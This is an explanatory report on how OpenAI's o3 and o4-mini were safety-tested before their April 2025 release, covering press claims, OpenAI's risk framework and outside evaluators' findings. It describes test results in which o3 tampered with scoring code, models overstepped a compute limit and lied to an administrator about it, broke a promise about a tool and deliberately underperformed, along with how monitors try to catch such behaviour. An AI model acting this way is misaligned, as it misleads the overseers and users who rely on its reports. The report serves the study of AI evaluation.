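# The shortened safety testing of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their April 2025 launch

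## What was o3, and who tests a model before it is released?

o3 and o4-mini are AI models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 16 April 2025. o3 was the company's most powerful reasoning model at the time, and o4-mini was smaller and cheaper. Before a release like this, OpenAI runs safety tests and lets a few outside organisations run their own, to learn whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. On 11 April, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that the company had sharply cut the time for this work. How much such a cut matters depends on how capable the models were and what decisions relied on the results.

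### What the models could do

o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, sometimes a very long one, to work through a problem before they answer or act. OpenAI trains them to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, successful attempts earn a reward, and training makes whatever led to the reward more likely next time. OpenAI (2025) reported in its launch post that it had used about ten times more computing power for this training of o3 than before, and that performance was still rising.

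OpenAI also trained both models in how and when to use tools. o3 could search the web, write and run Python code, and crop or rotate an image partway through its reasoning, and it could take many such steps in a row without human input. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models could not combine all of ChatGPT's tools in this way.

Tools made o3 more useful but harder to test. A model that can browse may find the answer to a test question online, which inflates its score. OpenAI (2025) discusses this problem in the two models' system card, the document in which the company reports their safety tests. A model that works through long sequences of actions also needs the software around it to work at every step, or it will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

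Testers had reason to expect a capable model. OpenAI had previewed o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds puzzles easy for people and hard for AI, had tested the preview. The preview scored 76% on the first version of the puzzles, and 88% once ARC Prize lifted the limits on computing power. Typical reasoning systems reached only about 30%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned too few answers for a fair score.

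OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was a different model from the December preview. The released model took images as well as text, was tuned for chat and other products, and used less computing power to produce its answers. The preview's training data had also included three quarters of the puzzle set. The December scores had raised expectations for o3, but they are a poor guide to the released model, so anyone who wanted to assess it had to run new tests.

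### From training to release

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what it can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. Evaluations of o3 started while the model was still in training. OpenAI ran automated evaluations throughout. Software runs and scores these tests, often using another model as the grader.

The next stage was to test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training and may differ from the version that customers eventually get. Both people and software tested them. OpenAI gave several near-final checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini to outside red teamers, whose job is to make a model behave badly or get past its safeguards. The red teamers compared anonymised answers from these checkpoints with answers from the older models GPT-4o and o1, and picked out the least safe. In a separate red-teaming campaign on biological risk, people spent about a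 thousand hours and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then checked a new automatic monitor against those conversations and found that it would have blocked all but four.

The launch candidate, the version the company intends to release, comes after the checkpoints. OpenAI ran a final round of automated evaluations on the launch candidates of both o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI handles the results under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for measuring severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. Staff compile the scores, and any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a risk threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research first.

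OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the policy, describes the group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. OpenAI (2025) had already described the group in a February update on the company's voluntary commitments. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms. The group advises on releases but cannot veto them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

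The last step is the release itself, with a system card.

Outside evaluators test a model at some point between its early checkpoints and its launch. Their testing window is the time they have to work on the model before results are due. This window can be shorter than the time between first access and release, because someone has to write up the results and OpenAI has to read them.

### Why the same model can get two scores

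Testers need time largely for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, retries or further training. Much of that work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model 50 programming tasks and it solves 20, a score of 40%. She then reads the failures and finds that in 18 of them the scaffold had cut off every file after its first 200 lines, so the model never received the code it had to fix. She repairs the scaffold and reruns those 18 tasks. The same model now solves 13 of them, which raises its score to 33 out of 50, or 66%. If her results had been due the day before she read the failures, she would have reported 40% in good faith.

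A model may fail such a test only because the tester has not yet found the way to get it to do the task. In the system card, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the models can do, and says that more prompting, longer runs, different scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen data) could reveal further abilities.

OpenAI tried to elicit the models' abilities. Among other methods, it tested helpful-only models, which are versions trained to answer every request, so that refusals would not hide an ability. A would-be poisoner who gets around the refusals can use that ability, so the tests need to measure it.

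### The High threshold

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI measures every major release in three areas of ability, called tracked categories. Each category has a High threshold, at which OpenAI must add safeguards, and a Critical threshold above it, at which OpenAI must have safeguards even during the model's development.

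| Tracked category | A model reaches High if it can | What OpenAI must then have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
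| AI self-improvement | help as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, working as assistant to each OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | strong security controls |

To prevent misuse, OpenAI could train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask and block some of it, or restrict access to people it trusts. A misaligned model is one that takes harmful actions without a malicious user directing it to. For a model at High, OpenAI has to describe its safeguards and the evidence that they work in a Safeguards Report, which the advisory group also reviews.

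Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the updated framework, it may release a High model if the safeguards are good enough. Classifying models correctly therefore matters more, because a model that should be rated High but tests below the High threshold can be released without the mandatory safeguards.

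The Safety Advisory Group found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any of the three categories. No Safeguards Report was necessary, but OpenAI still deployed some protections, including the biological-risk monitor.

OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross that threshold soon. It judged that o3 and o4-mini could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered this risk limited because such experts know so much themselves.

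On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, o3 and o4-mini both scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. On an open-ended test of repairing faulty lab protocols, only a helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat the median expert.

Given 12 attempts at each task, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges, which OpenAI judged insufficient for a High rating in cybersecurity. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for such scores in advance, but its framework does not give the figures, so outsiders cannot check the judgement from the scores alone. Tests on two simulated networks provide stronger evidence for it. Neither model could complete the attack on either network, even with hints, until OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code.

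In tests of self-improvement, o3 reproduced 44% of a set of real code changes by OpenAI's engineers, the best result of any model on that test. It scored 18% on a test of replicating published AI research from scratch, lower than the older o1. These results are well below what a good mid-career engineer could do.

### The outside evaluators

Five organisations outside OpenAI had early access to the two models for tests of this kind.

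METR, a research nonprofit, measures how much a model can do on its own. It expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

Apollo Research tests for in-context scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal given in its instructions or setting, against the wishes of its developer or user. One form of deception it looks for is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging is also a problem for other evaluators, because it would make a capable model look weak.

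Pattern Labs, a security organisation, measures skill at cyberattacks, such as avoiding detection and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had access to test the models' cyber and biological abilities. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, had access to test those abilities, as well as chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI had tested o1 together before its release. In their joint report (2024), they called the findings preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time". OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini summarizes findings from METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, but includes no results from either government.

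OpenAI gave all of this access voluntarily. Under the framework, it brings in third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". An evaluator can ask for an earlier start or a later deadline but can't require OpenAI to agree.

Publishing a safety report also depends on the company keeping its word. Goldman and Kahn noted that in the same week OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

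### The order of events

- **December 2024:** OpenAI previews o3, and ARC Prize announces the preview's scores.
- **11 April 2025:** The Financial Times publishes its report. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays it the same morning: where OpenAI once allowed months for safety testing, it now gives days.
- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI publishes version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
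- **16 April 2025:** OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, with the system card.

The two models were the first that OpenAI released under its new framework, which it had published the day before. Most of the testing must have taken place before anyone outside the company could see the final rules OpenAI would use to judge the results.

OpenAI's current web copy of the system card gives the publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the models came out. The PDF and the page on which OpenAI (2025) announced the card both give 16 April 2025. The web copy also includes a section on chain-of-thought evaluations that OpenAI added on 24 April 2026, a year after o3 came out, so the web copy is not evidence of what the company had published at launch.

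## What did the press report, and how strong is its evidence?

Cristina Criddle's article in the Financial Times drew on accounts from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. She reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate the company's newest models, compared with several months in the past, and that some testers had less than a week for o3.

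Her sources also said that the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. They blamed competition. OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, one of many summaries of the article. Criddle also reported complaints about missing fine-tuning tests and the use of checkpoints, and OpenAI's answer that automation had made its testing faster.

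### The people Criddle quoted

One of her sources, who was testing o3 at the time, told her, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reproduces the passage. The tester thought OpenAI was hurrying because demand had grown, and called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". This person was close to the work, but the quoted remarks are an opinion of it, and they include no dates and identify no test that the person had to skip.

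Another source, who had tested GPT-4, recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI had given testers six months before releasing that model in 2023. This is probably the most useful claim in the article, because it gives a reason to think that testing time matters. If the testers had stopped after a week, or even a month, they would have missed those capabilities.

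It is hard to infer from those two months how long o3's testing needed to be, though. Criddle did not report what the capabilities were or why it took so long to find them. They may have been hard to elicit. The testers may also have spent the first weeks working out how to test an unfamiliar kind of model, and o3's testers could reuse some of that work. The same person said of OpenAI's current approach, "They are just not prioritising public safety at all," but Criddle did not say whether this person was involved in testing o3.

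Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name, complained that no law requires AI companies to tell the public what their models can do and that the companies are all in a hurry, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. TipRanks' *OpenAI Slammed for Reducing AI Safety Tests and Increasing ‘Weaponisation’ Risks* notes that the European Union's AI Act was to require safety tests of the most powerful models from later that year. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had only voluntary commitments to the British and American governments. Kokotajlo's comment helps explain why a company could shorten its tests without breaking a rule, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so, because he was describing the law and the incentives and no longer worked there.

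### How many testers had only days?

The article's most specific figure, less than a week, applied to "some" testers. Criddle did not say how many testers that was or how long each group had, and the differences between groups could have been large.

*Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI's December 2024 call for applications, invited independent safety researchers to try its next models early, alongside its own staff, its red teamers and its usual outside evaluators. VentureBeat reported at the time that applicants could choose between o3 and the smaller o3-mini. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, three months before Criddle's article. A researcher accepted that winter might have had a version of o3 for many weeks, but it would have been an early version, not the model OpenAI released in April.

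OpenAI's staff were also running automated evaluations throughout o3's training, so "days" cannot describe all of o3's testing. It most likely describes the time people had with a version close to release. That would still be a serious complaint, because those versions are the most like the model that customers get.

Most retellings dropped the word "some" when they described the testers who had little time. The Decoder reported that testers had just days to evaluate o3, and Windows Central that a launch the following week would give testers less than a week. Semafor described short testing as a general company policy. These retellings followed the Financial Times's own headline, which said OpenAI had slashed testing time, without distinguishing between testers.

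Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a security company's repost of a ZDNET story, also changed the sourcing. It describes all eight people as staff or outside testers who had "just days" to test. Eight first-hand accounts would be much better evidence than Criddle offered, because someone can be familiar with a company's testing as a manager, colleague or former employee without having had to meet a testing deadline.

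### A forecast that came true

Criddle published her article five days before the launch. She wrote that OpenAI was pushing to release o3 as early as the following week, but that the date could change. The figure of less than a week for testing was therefore partly a forecast, because the testers had not finished their work. If OpenAI had delayed the launch by two weeks, they might have had nearly three weeks.

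OpenAI did launch o3 the following week. This makes Criddle's sources only slightly more credible, because the approximate date was already public. On 4 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that the company would release o3 and o4-mini "after all, probably in a couple of weeks". Willison (2025) copied the post to his blog the same day.

Altman's post opens with "change of plans", which may support the article better. If OpenAI decided only around the start of April to release o3 as a separate product, testers of the release version would have started late, and some could easily have had only a few days. This is an inference. OpenAI may have decided well before Altman announced it, and it had reasons to test a model this capable whether or not it planned to sell it separately.

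### What unnamed sources can establish

Apart from Kokotajlo, the critics quoted here are anonymous, so readers cannot check where they work or what motives they might have. Outside evaluators have an interest in longer access because it makes their work easier and better. Former employees may have quarrels with the company. Having eight sources makes it less likely that one aggrieved person was behind the story, but the sources may not be independent, since people who work together tend to share their complaints.

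Testers who criticise a company also have good reasons to keep their names out of the press. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Evaluators may also need the company's permission to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. If the people testing o3 had similar terms, they could have lost access to the next model by complaining under their own names during the work. Their anonymity is therefore a weak reason to doubt them.

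OpenAI's own reaction is a stronger reason to believe the basic claim that testing time was cut. According to Windows Central, the company said that automating some of its tests had allowed it to spend less time on them, which accepts that there was a reduction. On 15 April, the day before the launch, a reporter for Obsolete, a Substack newsletter on the AI industry, asked the company about the article. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the new Preparedness Framework, but the newsletter's account includes no figure for how long anyone had tested o3. If every tester had had months, OpenAI could have rebutted the article by giving the dates.

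Such sources can judge how long the testing lasted more easily than how thorough it was. They are among the best witnesses to their own working conditions. Someone testing o3 in April 2025 would have known when their access began, when their results were due and what they had to leave out, and anyone who had tested earlier models could compare. The o3 tester's "we" suggests that this person had taken part in earlier rounds, possibly as an employee.

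Outside testers would have known much less about other people's testing than about their own. In a later account of its work with outside assessors, OpenAI wrote that it had given them early checkpoints and "select evaluation results". Groups working on cybersecurity and biology could test models with and without safety measures, while several others could read the models' chains of thought. If the arrangements for o3 were similar, an outside tester could have seen that her own work was rushed and still not have known which tests OpenAI's staff had run or what the other groups had found. She would also not have seen how the Safety Advisory Group used her results.

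Employees do not necessarily see more. A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" inside the company. This person had never been sure what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises or which staff were responsible. That is a criticism of OpenAI, but also a reason to be careful with any one insider's opinion of the whole programme. Eight insiders could cover much more of it between them if they worked on different parts. Criddle did not say whether they did, and such details might have identified them.

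The article is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had given at least some of its testers less time, and weaker evidence that its testing as a whole had become less thorough. Its only evidence that the company had missed a danger in o3 is the fears of the people involved, and it gives no example of such a danger.

### How other outlets repeated the story

Nearly all of this coverage goes back to the same eight people, so dozens of headlines do not amount to independent confirmation. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarised Criddle's article on the day it appeared. It added its own background, including a remark that the AI industry was shifting its attention from training models to inference (running trained models). The remark also appears in Storyboard18, which describes the shift as OpenAI's own and says it brings new risks.

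The accounts also name different competitors. The Decoder lists Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek as background, while Jikguard makes DeepSeek part of the sources' explanation. City AM's wording of a current tester's remarks matches none of the other accounts. The wording shared by Windows Central and TipRanks is a safer guide to what the tester said.

A few outlets added material of their own. ZDNET interviewed Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, who argued that AI systems can go wrong in more ways as they gain access to more data and software tools. He said that more time for testing was important, but that wider access for independent testers was more important. He was speaking about AI testing in general and did not claim to know how OpenAI had tested o3.

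Windows Central recalled a 2024 report that OpenAI had rushed the launch of GPT-4o and sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said of that release. Because this complaint concerns a different model, it supports the idea of a pattern. It also complicates the contrast between months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3. If the safety team was already short of time in 2024, long testing had stopped being the norm well before o3.

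In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits ruled out large tests in the time they had. These testers were describing the industry in general, more than a year after o3, and they remembered weeks as normal, while Criddle's sources had remembered months. Their accounts make it less likely that Criddle had simply found a few unusually unhappy people, but they don't show what happened in April 2025.

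An on-the-record statement from METR soon supported the reporting in the case of o3. METR wrote that it had had "relatively little time" with the model. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* cited this remark alongside the Financial Times report.

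## How much time and access did the outside evaluators have, and what did they say about the limits?

METR's "relatively little time" with the models was 15 days, according to the system card. METR is the only one of the five outside organisations whose testing time OpenAI gave. For the other four, OpenAI stated what they had access to test and, in two cases, what they found.

| Evaluator | Stated time | Subject of the tests | Findings in the system card |
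|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 15 days | ability to work autonomously; reward hacking | yes |
| Apollo Research | none | deception, scheming, sabotage | yes, but the detailed deception results are private |
| Pattern Labs | none | skill at cyberattacks | yes |
| US AISI | none | cyber and biological abilities | none |
| UK AISI | none | cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities; an early version of the safeguards | none |

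OpenAI wrote that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of the two models. Except in METR's case, it did not specify which version produced which result.

### METR's 15 days

METR seems to have described the period differently. Substack author miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes METR as saying that it worked on o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks". miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it, so the quotation may be inaccurate, but The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* also gives three weeks.

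The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days make three weeks. OpenAI may instead have counted calendar days, and METR may have included time for setup or writing.

Whether its 15 days were calendar days or working days, METR was not one of the testers who had less than a week for o3, unless the Financial Times's sources meant a week with one particular version. METR also started before Altman announced the change of plans on 4 April, when most people did not yet know that the release was coming. OpenAI published its summary of METR's work on 16 April, so 15 consecutive calendar days must have begun by 2 April, and 15 working days by 27 March.

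OpenAI's figure covers both how early METR got access and how long the work lasted. It doesn't show how many people worked on the models or whether they had access to both models throughout.

METR's normal procedure gives some idea of what fits into 15 days. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it has kept up to date since February 2026, METR estimates that measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two calendar weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in the connection. Next, they try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start the real test, with six independent runs of every task, or about a thousand in all.

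Those thousand runs should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart some of them. Software and staff then search the runs for reward hacking, and several people review each suspicious run before anyone calculates a score. METR also checks whether the model ran out of its text allowance before finishing.

METR was describing its current procedure, which uses more tasks than it had in April 2025. Still, 15 days looks like enough time to measure both o3 and o4-mini in the usual way, with little left to investigate anything strange, such as some of o3's behavior.

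OpenAI gave METR access to the models, a subset of its internal evaluation results, and context to help METR interpret its own results. The internal results were useful because an evaluator that scores far below the company on a similar test has reason to suspect a problem with its own scaffold. But OpenAI chose the subset, so METR could not use it to check for results that OpenAI had left out.

### What METR measured

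METR estimated o3's time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes and o4-mini's at about 1 hour 15 minutes. According to OpenAI's summary, these were longer than those of any other public model and longer than METR had projected from earlier trends.

To get such a figure, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which gives a probability of success for each task length. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve can be written as

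p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 90 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 22 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of six hours. The value of b is only for illustration.

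The 90-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long o3 can work before it stops. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that o3 could do half of any professional's 90-minute jobs, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria and need no background knowledge of a particular project. METR compares the model with a capable new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the code.

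METR had updated its tasks for this evaluation, so OpenAI cautioned against comparing the results directly with METR's earlier work. METR (2026) has since revised its estimates for many models, mostly within the original margins of error.

### The cheating that METR caught

METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's task attempts. The Decoder gives the figure as 1–2%. The rate varied a lot between tasks. In Optimize a Kernel, the model has to make a particular operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring instead. One of its methods was to replace the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short running time.

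The Decoder describes another case in which o3 was supposed to calculate some values. It found the correct answers in the memory of the program testing it and submitted those.

The kernel task also shows why the number of runs matters. If o3 cheats on 5 runs in 24, a tester who runs the task once has a 79% chance of seeing no cheating. With six runs, METR's current standard, that chance is still about 25%, and with 24 runs it is below 1%. Even 24 runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 40%.

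METR scored each successful hack as zero. That seems right for measuring what a model can reliably do for its user, since a fake speed-up is useless. But the model may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, in which case the zeros understate its ability. METR may also have missed some hacks, so the true rate could be higher than the 1% it detected. Any hacks it missed would have counted as successes, making the time horizon slightly too high.

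### Why o3's reasoning mattered

METR could catch o3 replacing a timing function because the replacement was visible in the code. Sandbagging may leave no such evidence, because a model that fails a task on purpose can give the same wrong answer as a model that doesn't know how to do it.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten chemistry problems and it gets four wrong. From the answers alone, she would conclude that it has some gaps in its knowledge of chemistry. If she can also read its chain of thought, she might find that on two of the four it worked out the correct answer, wrote that a high score could lead to restrictions, and then gave a different answer. She would raise her estimate of its ability from six out of ten to eight. She would also have evidence that the model deliberately underperformed to avoid restrictions, which is much more worrying than its chemistry score.

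According to OpenAI's summary, METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable there. Reliably detecting sandbagging or reward hacking would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. The summary's wording implies that METR did not have access to o3's full chain of thought, although OpenAI does not state this outright. If so, METR's failure to find sandbagging is weak evidence that there was none.

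There is good reason to think that the chain of thought would have helped. In the section that it added to the system card in April 2026, OpenAI compared automatic monitors that could see different parts of a model's work. Those that could read the chain of thought were substantially more informative than those that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the chain was longer. (OpenAI names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the tested model in one sentence, probably text left over from another card, since it goes on to compare o3 with o1.)

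OpenAI also measured how well o3 could follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. On longer chains it almost never could, with a score approaching 1%. A model with so little control over its chain of thought would probably find it hard to hide a plan to underperform there, although a model that wants to hide its reasoning is in a different situation from one that has been told to change it.

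METR had better access to GPT-5, released in August 2025. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating.

Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning may still miss sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes experiments in which the institute told models to sandbag and then tried to catch them. Monitors that read outputs and chains of thought became less accurate as the tasks got harder. One likely reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can confuse these with deliberate ones. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In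 a few, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. UK AISI accepts that models may have sandbagged in ways its monitors can't detect.

Access to o3's reasoning could have made METR's weak evidence moderately good, but nobody at the time had a method that would have made it conclusive.

### What METR thought its tests could establish

METR did not take its results to mean that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But it thought that testing a model's abilities after training has finished lets outsiders give only limited assurances about its safety. According to OpenAI's summary, stronger assurances might require testing models during development, testing them for sandbagging, and accounting for known elicitation gaps, which are differences between what testers got a model to do and what it could do.

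Testing during development would help in at least two ways. Evaluators who have followed a model through training can see if its score on a dangerous skill suddenly drops while related scores keep rising, which would be a reason to look for sandbagging. They can also warn the company about a model while only its own staff are using it, and a test shortly before release comes too late for that.

Extra days would have helped METR most directly with elicitation, because it could have tried more scaffolds and repaired more spurious failures. But another month with the same models and the same access to their outputs would have done little to settle whether the models were sandbagging. The Decoder quotes METR's more general opinion that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". METR still held a version of this view in June 2026, when it wrote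 that checking whether a model had merely learned to evade monitoring "requires deep access to internal systems".

METR complained about both the time it had to test o3 and the kind of test it could run, but newspapers reported almost entirely on the time.

### Apollo Research: deception, and some missing runs

OpenAI did not state how long Apollo Research spent assessing o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists Apollo's assessments of many companies' models, has a short entry on the two models but does not give a testing period either.

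Apollo gave the models a goal, strongly nudged them to pursue it, and put them in situations where deception would help. OpenAI reports that both models scored lower than o1 on tests of in-context scheming but still sometimes deceived their developers and users. In one test, a model had 100 credits of computing power for an urgent job that needed more, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the original amount. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it.

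The models also sandbagged in Apollo's tests when given a goal, and o3 did so even when its instructions contained no goal. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in its ordinary tasks, but Apollo had designed its tests to bring it out. Apollo's finding doesn't show that o3 held back in METR's tests, where it may have had no reason to, but it does mean that METR was right to take the possibility seriously.

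For these tests of scheming, Apollo ran each model at least 100 times per evaluation. A behaviour that occurs 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. Apollo kept the detailed results of its separate strategic deception tests private, so outsiders can't check how often the models deceived anyone in those tests.

Apollo tested sabotage much less thoroughly. These tests measure whether a model can damage another AI model, for instance by building in a hidden backdoor or making it perform worse. Apollo explicitly instructed the models to do this, so the scores don't show whether o3 would sabotage anything unprompted. Apollo used three long evaluations, each with three levels of difficulty. It planned up to five runs of each and reported the best score, usually an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model hits most of its targets with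 few false hits.

o3 scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.17 for o4-mini and 0.05 for the older o3-mini. But Apollo added that "due to operational constraints" some models and evaluations had fewer than five runs, and in some cases just one. For certain o3 evaluations it could not obtain any results. It therefore called its assessment a conservative lower bound on what the models could do.

A made-up example shows how much the missing runs could matter. Suppose a model finds a good way to sabotage its target in 30% of runs, scoring 0.6, and scores 0.1 in the rest. A tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of reporting only 0.1. If she runs it five times and reports the best result, that chance falls to 17%. Her average reported score would rise from 0.25 with one run to about 0.52 with five, even though the model and its worst-case danger are the same.

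The comparison between models is less reliable than the individual scores, because Apollo did not publish the number of runs behind each one. The real gap between o3's 0.58 and o4-mini's 0.17 is probably larger if o3 had fewer runs, but may be smaller if o4-mini did. Apollo also did not explain how it treated the o3 evaluations that produced no results. If it left them out of the average and they were difficult, o3's average over the full set might have been lower than 0.58. A best score from too few runs can fairly be called a "lower bound", but an average with tests missing is not necessarily one.

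Apollo did not say what the operational constraints were. They could have been usage limits, broken infrastructure or the cost of long runs. Apollo did not blame a lack of time, so its missing runs don't show that OpenAI gave it too little. But the published assessment was incomplete, and OpenAI released o3 without the rest, either because it did not wait or because Apollo could not supply it.

Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm through scheming. It was more concerned about smaller harms in everyday use, such as a model misleading its user about a mistake and leaving faulty code behind. It suggested that examining the models' internal reasoning could take the assessment further, much as METR had. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* later reported that GPT-5 also deceived, but at lower rates than o3.

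Deception is not one of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's framework, so Apollo's results alone could not have put o3 at the High threshold. More runs would mainly have helped OpenAI and its customers learn more about the model.

### Pattern Labs: no hard challenges solved

Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, tested the models on three kinds of cyberattack challenge. In their accounts of the work, neither OpenAI nor Irregular states how long the testing lasted or what the terms of access were.

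| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average success, avoiding detection | 51% | 51% |
| Average success, network attacks | 29% | 25% |
| Average success, vulnerabilities | 29% | 34% |

Each model solved 23 of the 36 challenges (64%), although neither had an average success rate above 51% in any category. This is probably because a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in several attempts. If so, both models could solve many of the challenges, but not consistently. The 64% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again.

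o3 solved several challenges that o3-mini had failed. Pattern Labs nevertheless concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own account, Irregular wrote that the two models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool".

This conclusion depends largely on just four hard challenges. A model that could solve a third of all challenges at that level would still fail all four about 20% of the time, so solving none of them is compatible with a fair amount of ability. Neither model could complete OpenAI's own network tests without being given part of the solution, which makes it more believable that the failures reflect a real lack of ability.

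When the models had a target's source code, they sometimes compiled it to make a practice copy, as a sensible human attacker might. Some attempts failed because the models found a key piece of information that would have let them get further in, then ignored it. OpenAI's summary also mentions that a model could mistake a minor setback for a serious failure and abandon its whole strategy.

It seems that a better scaffold could reduce some of these weaknesses. For example, if software kept a list of every password the model had found and showed it the list before each step, the model would be less likely to overlook a useful one. Pattern Labs may have tried something like this, but it does not describe its scaffold in its published account.

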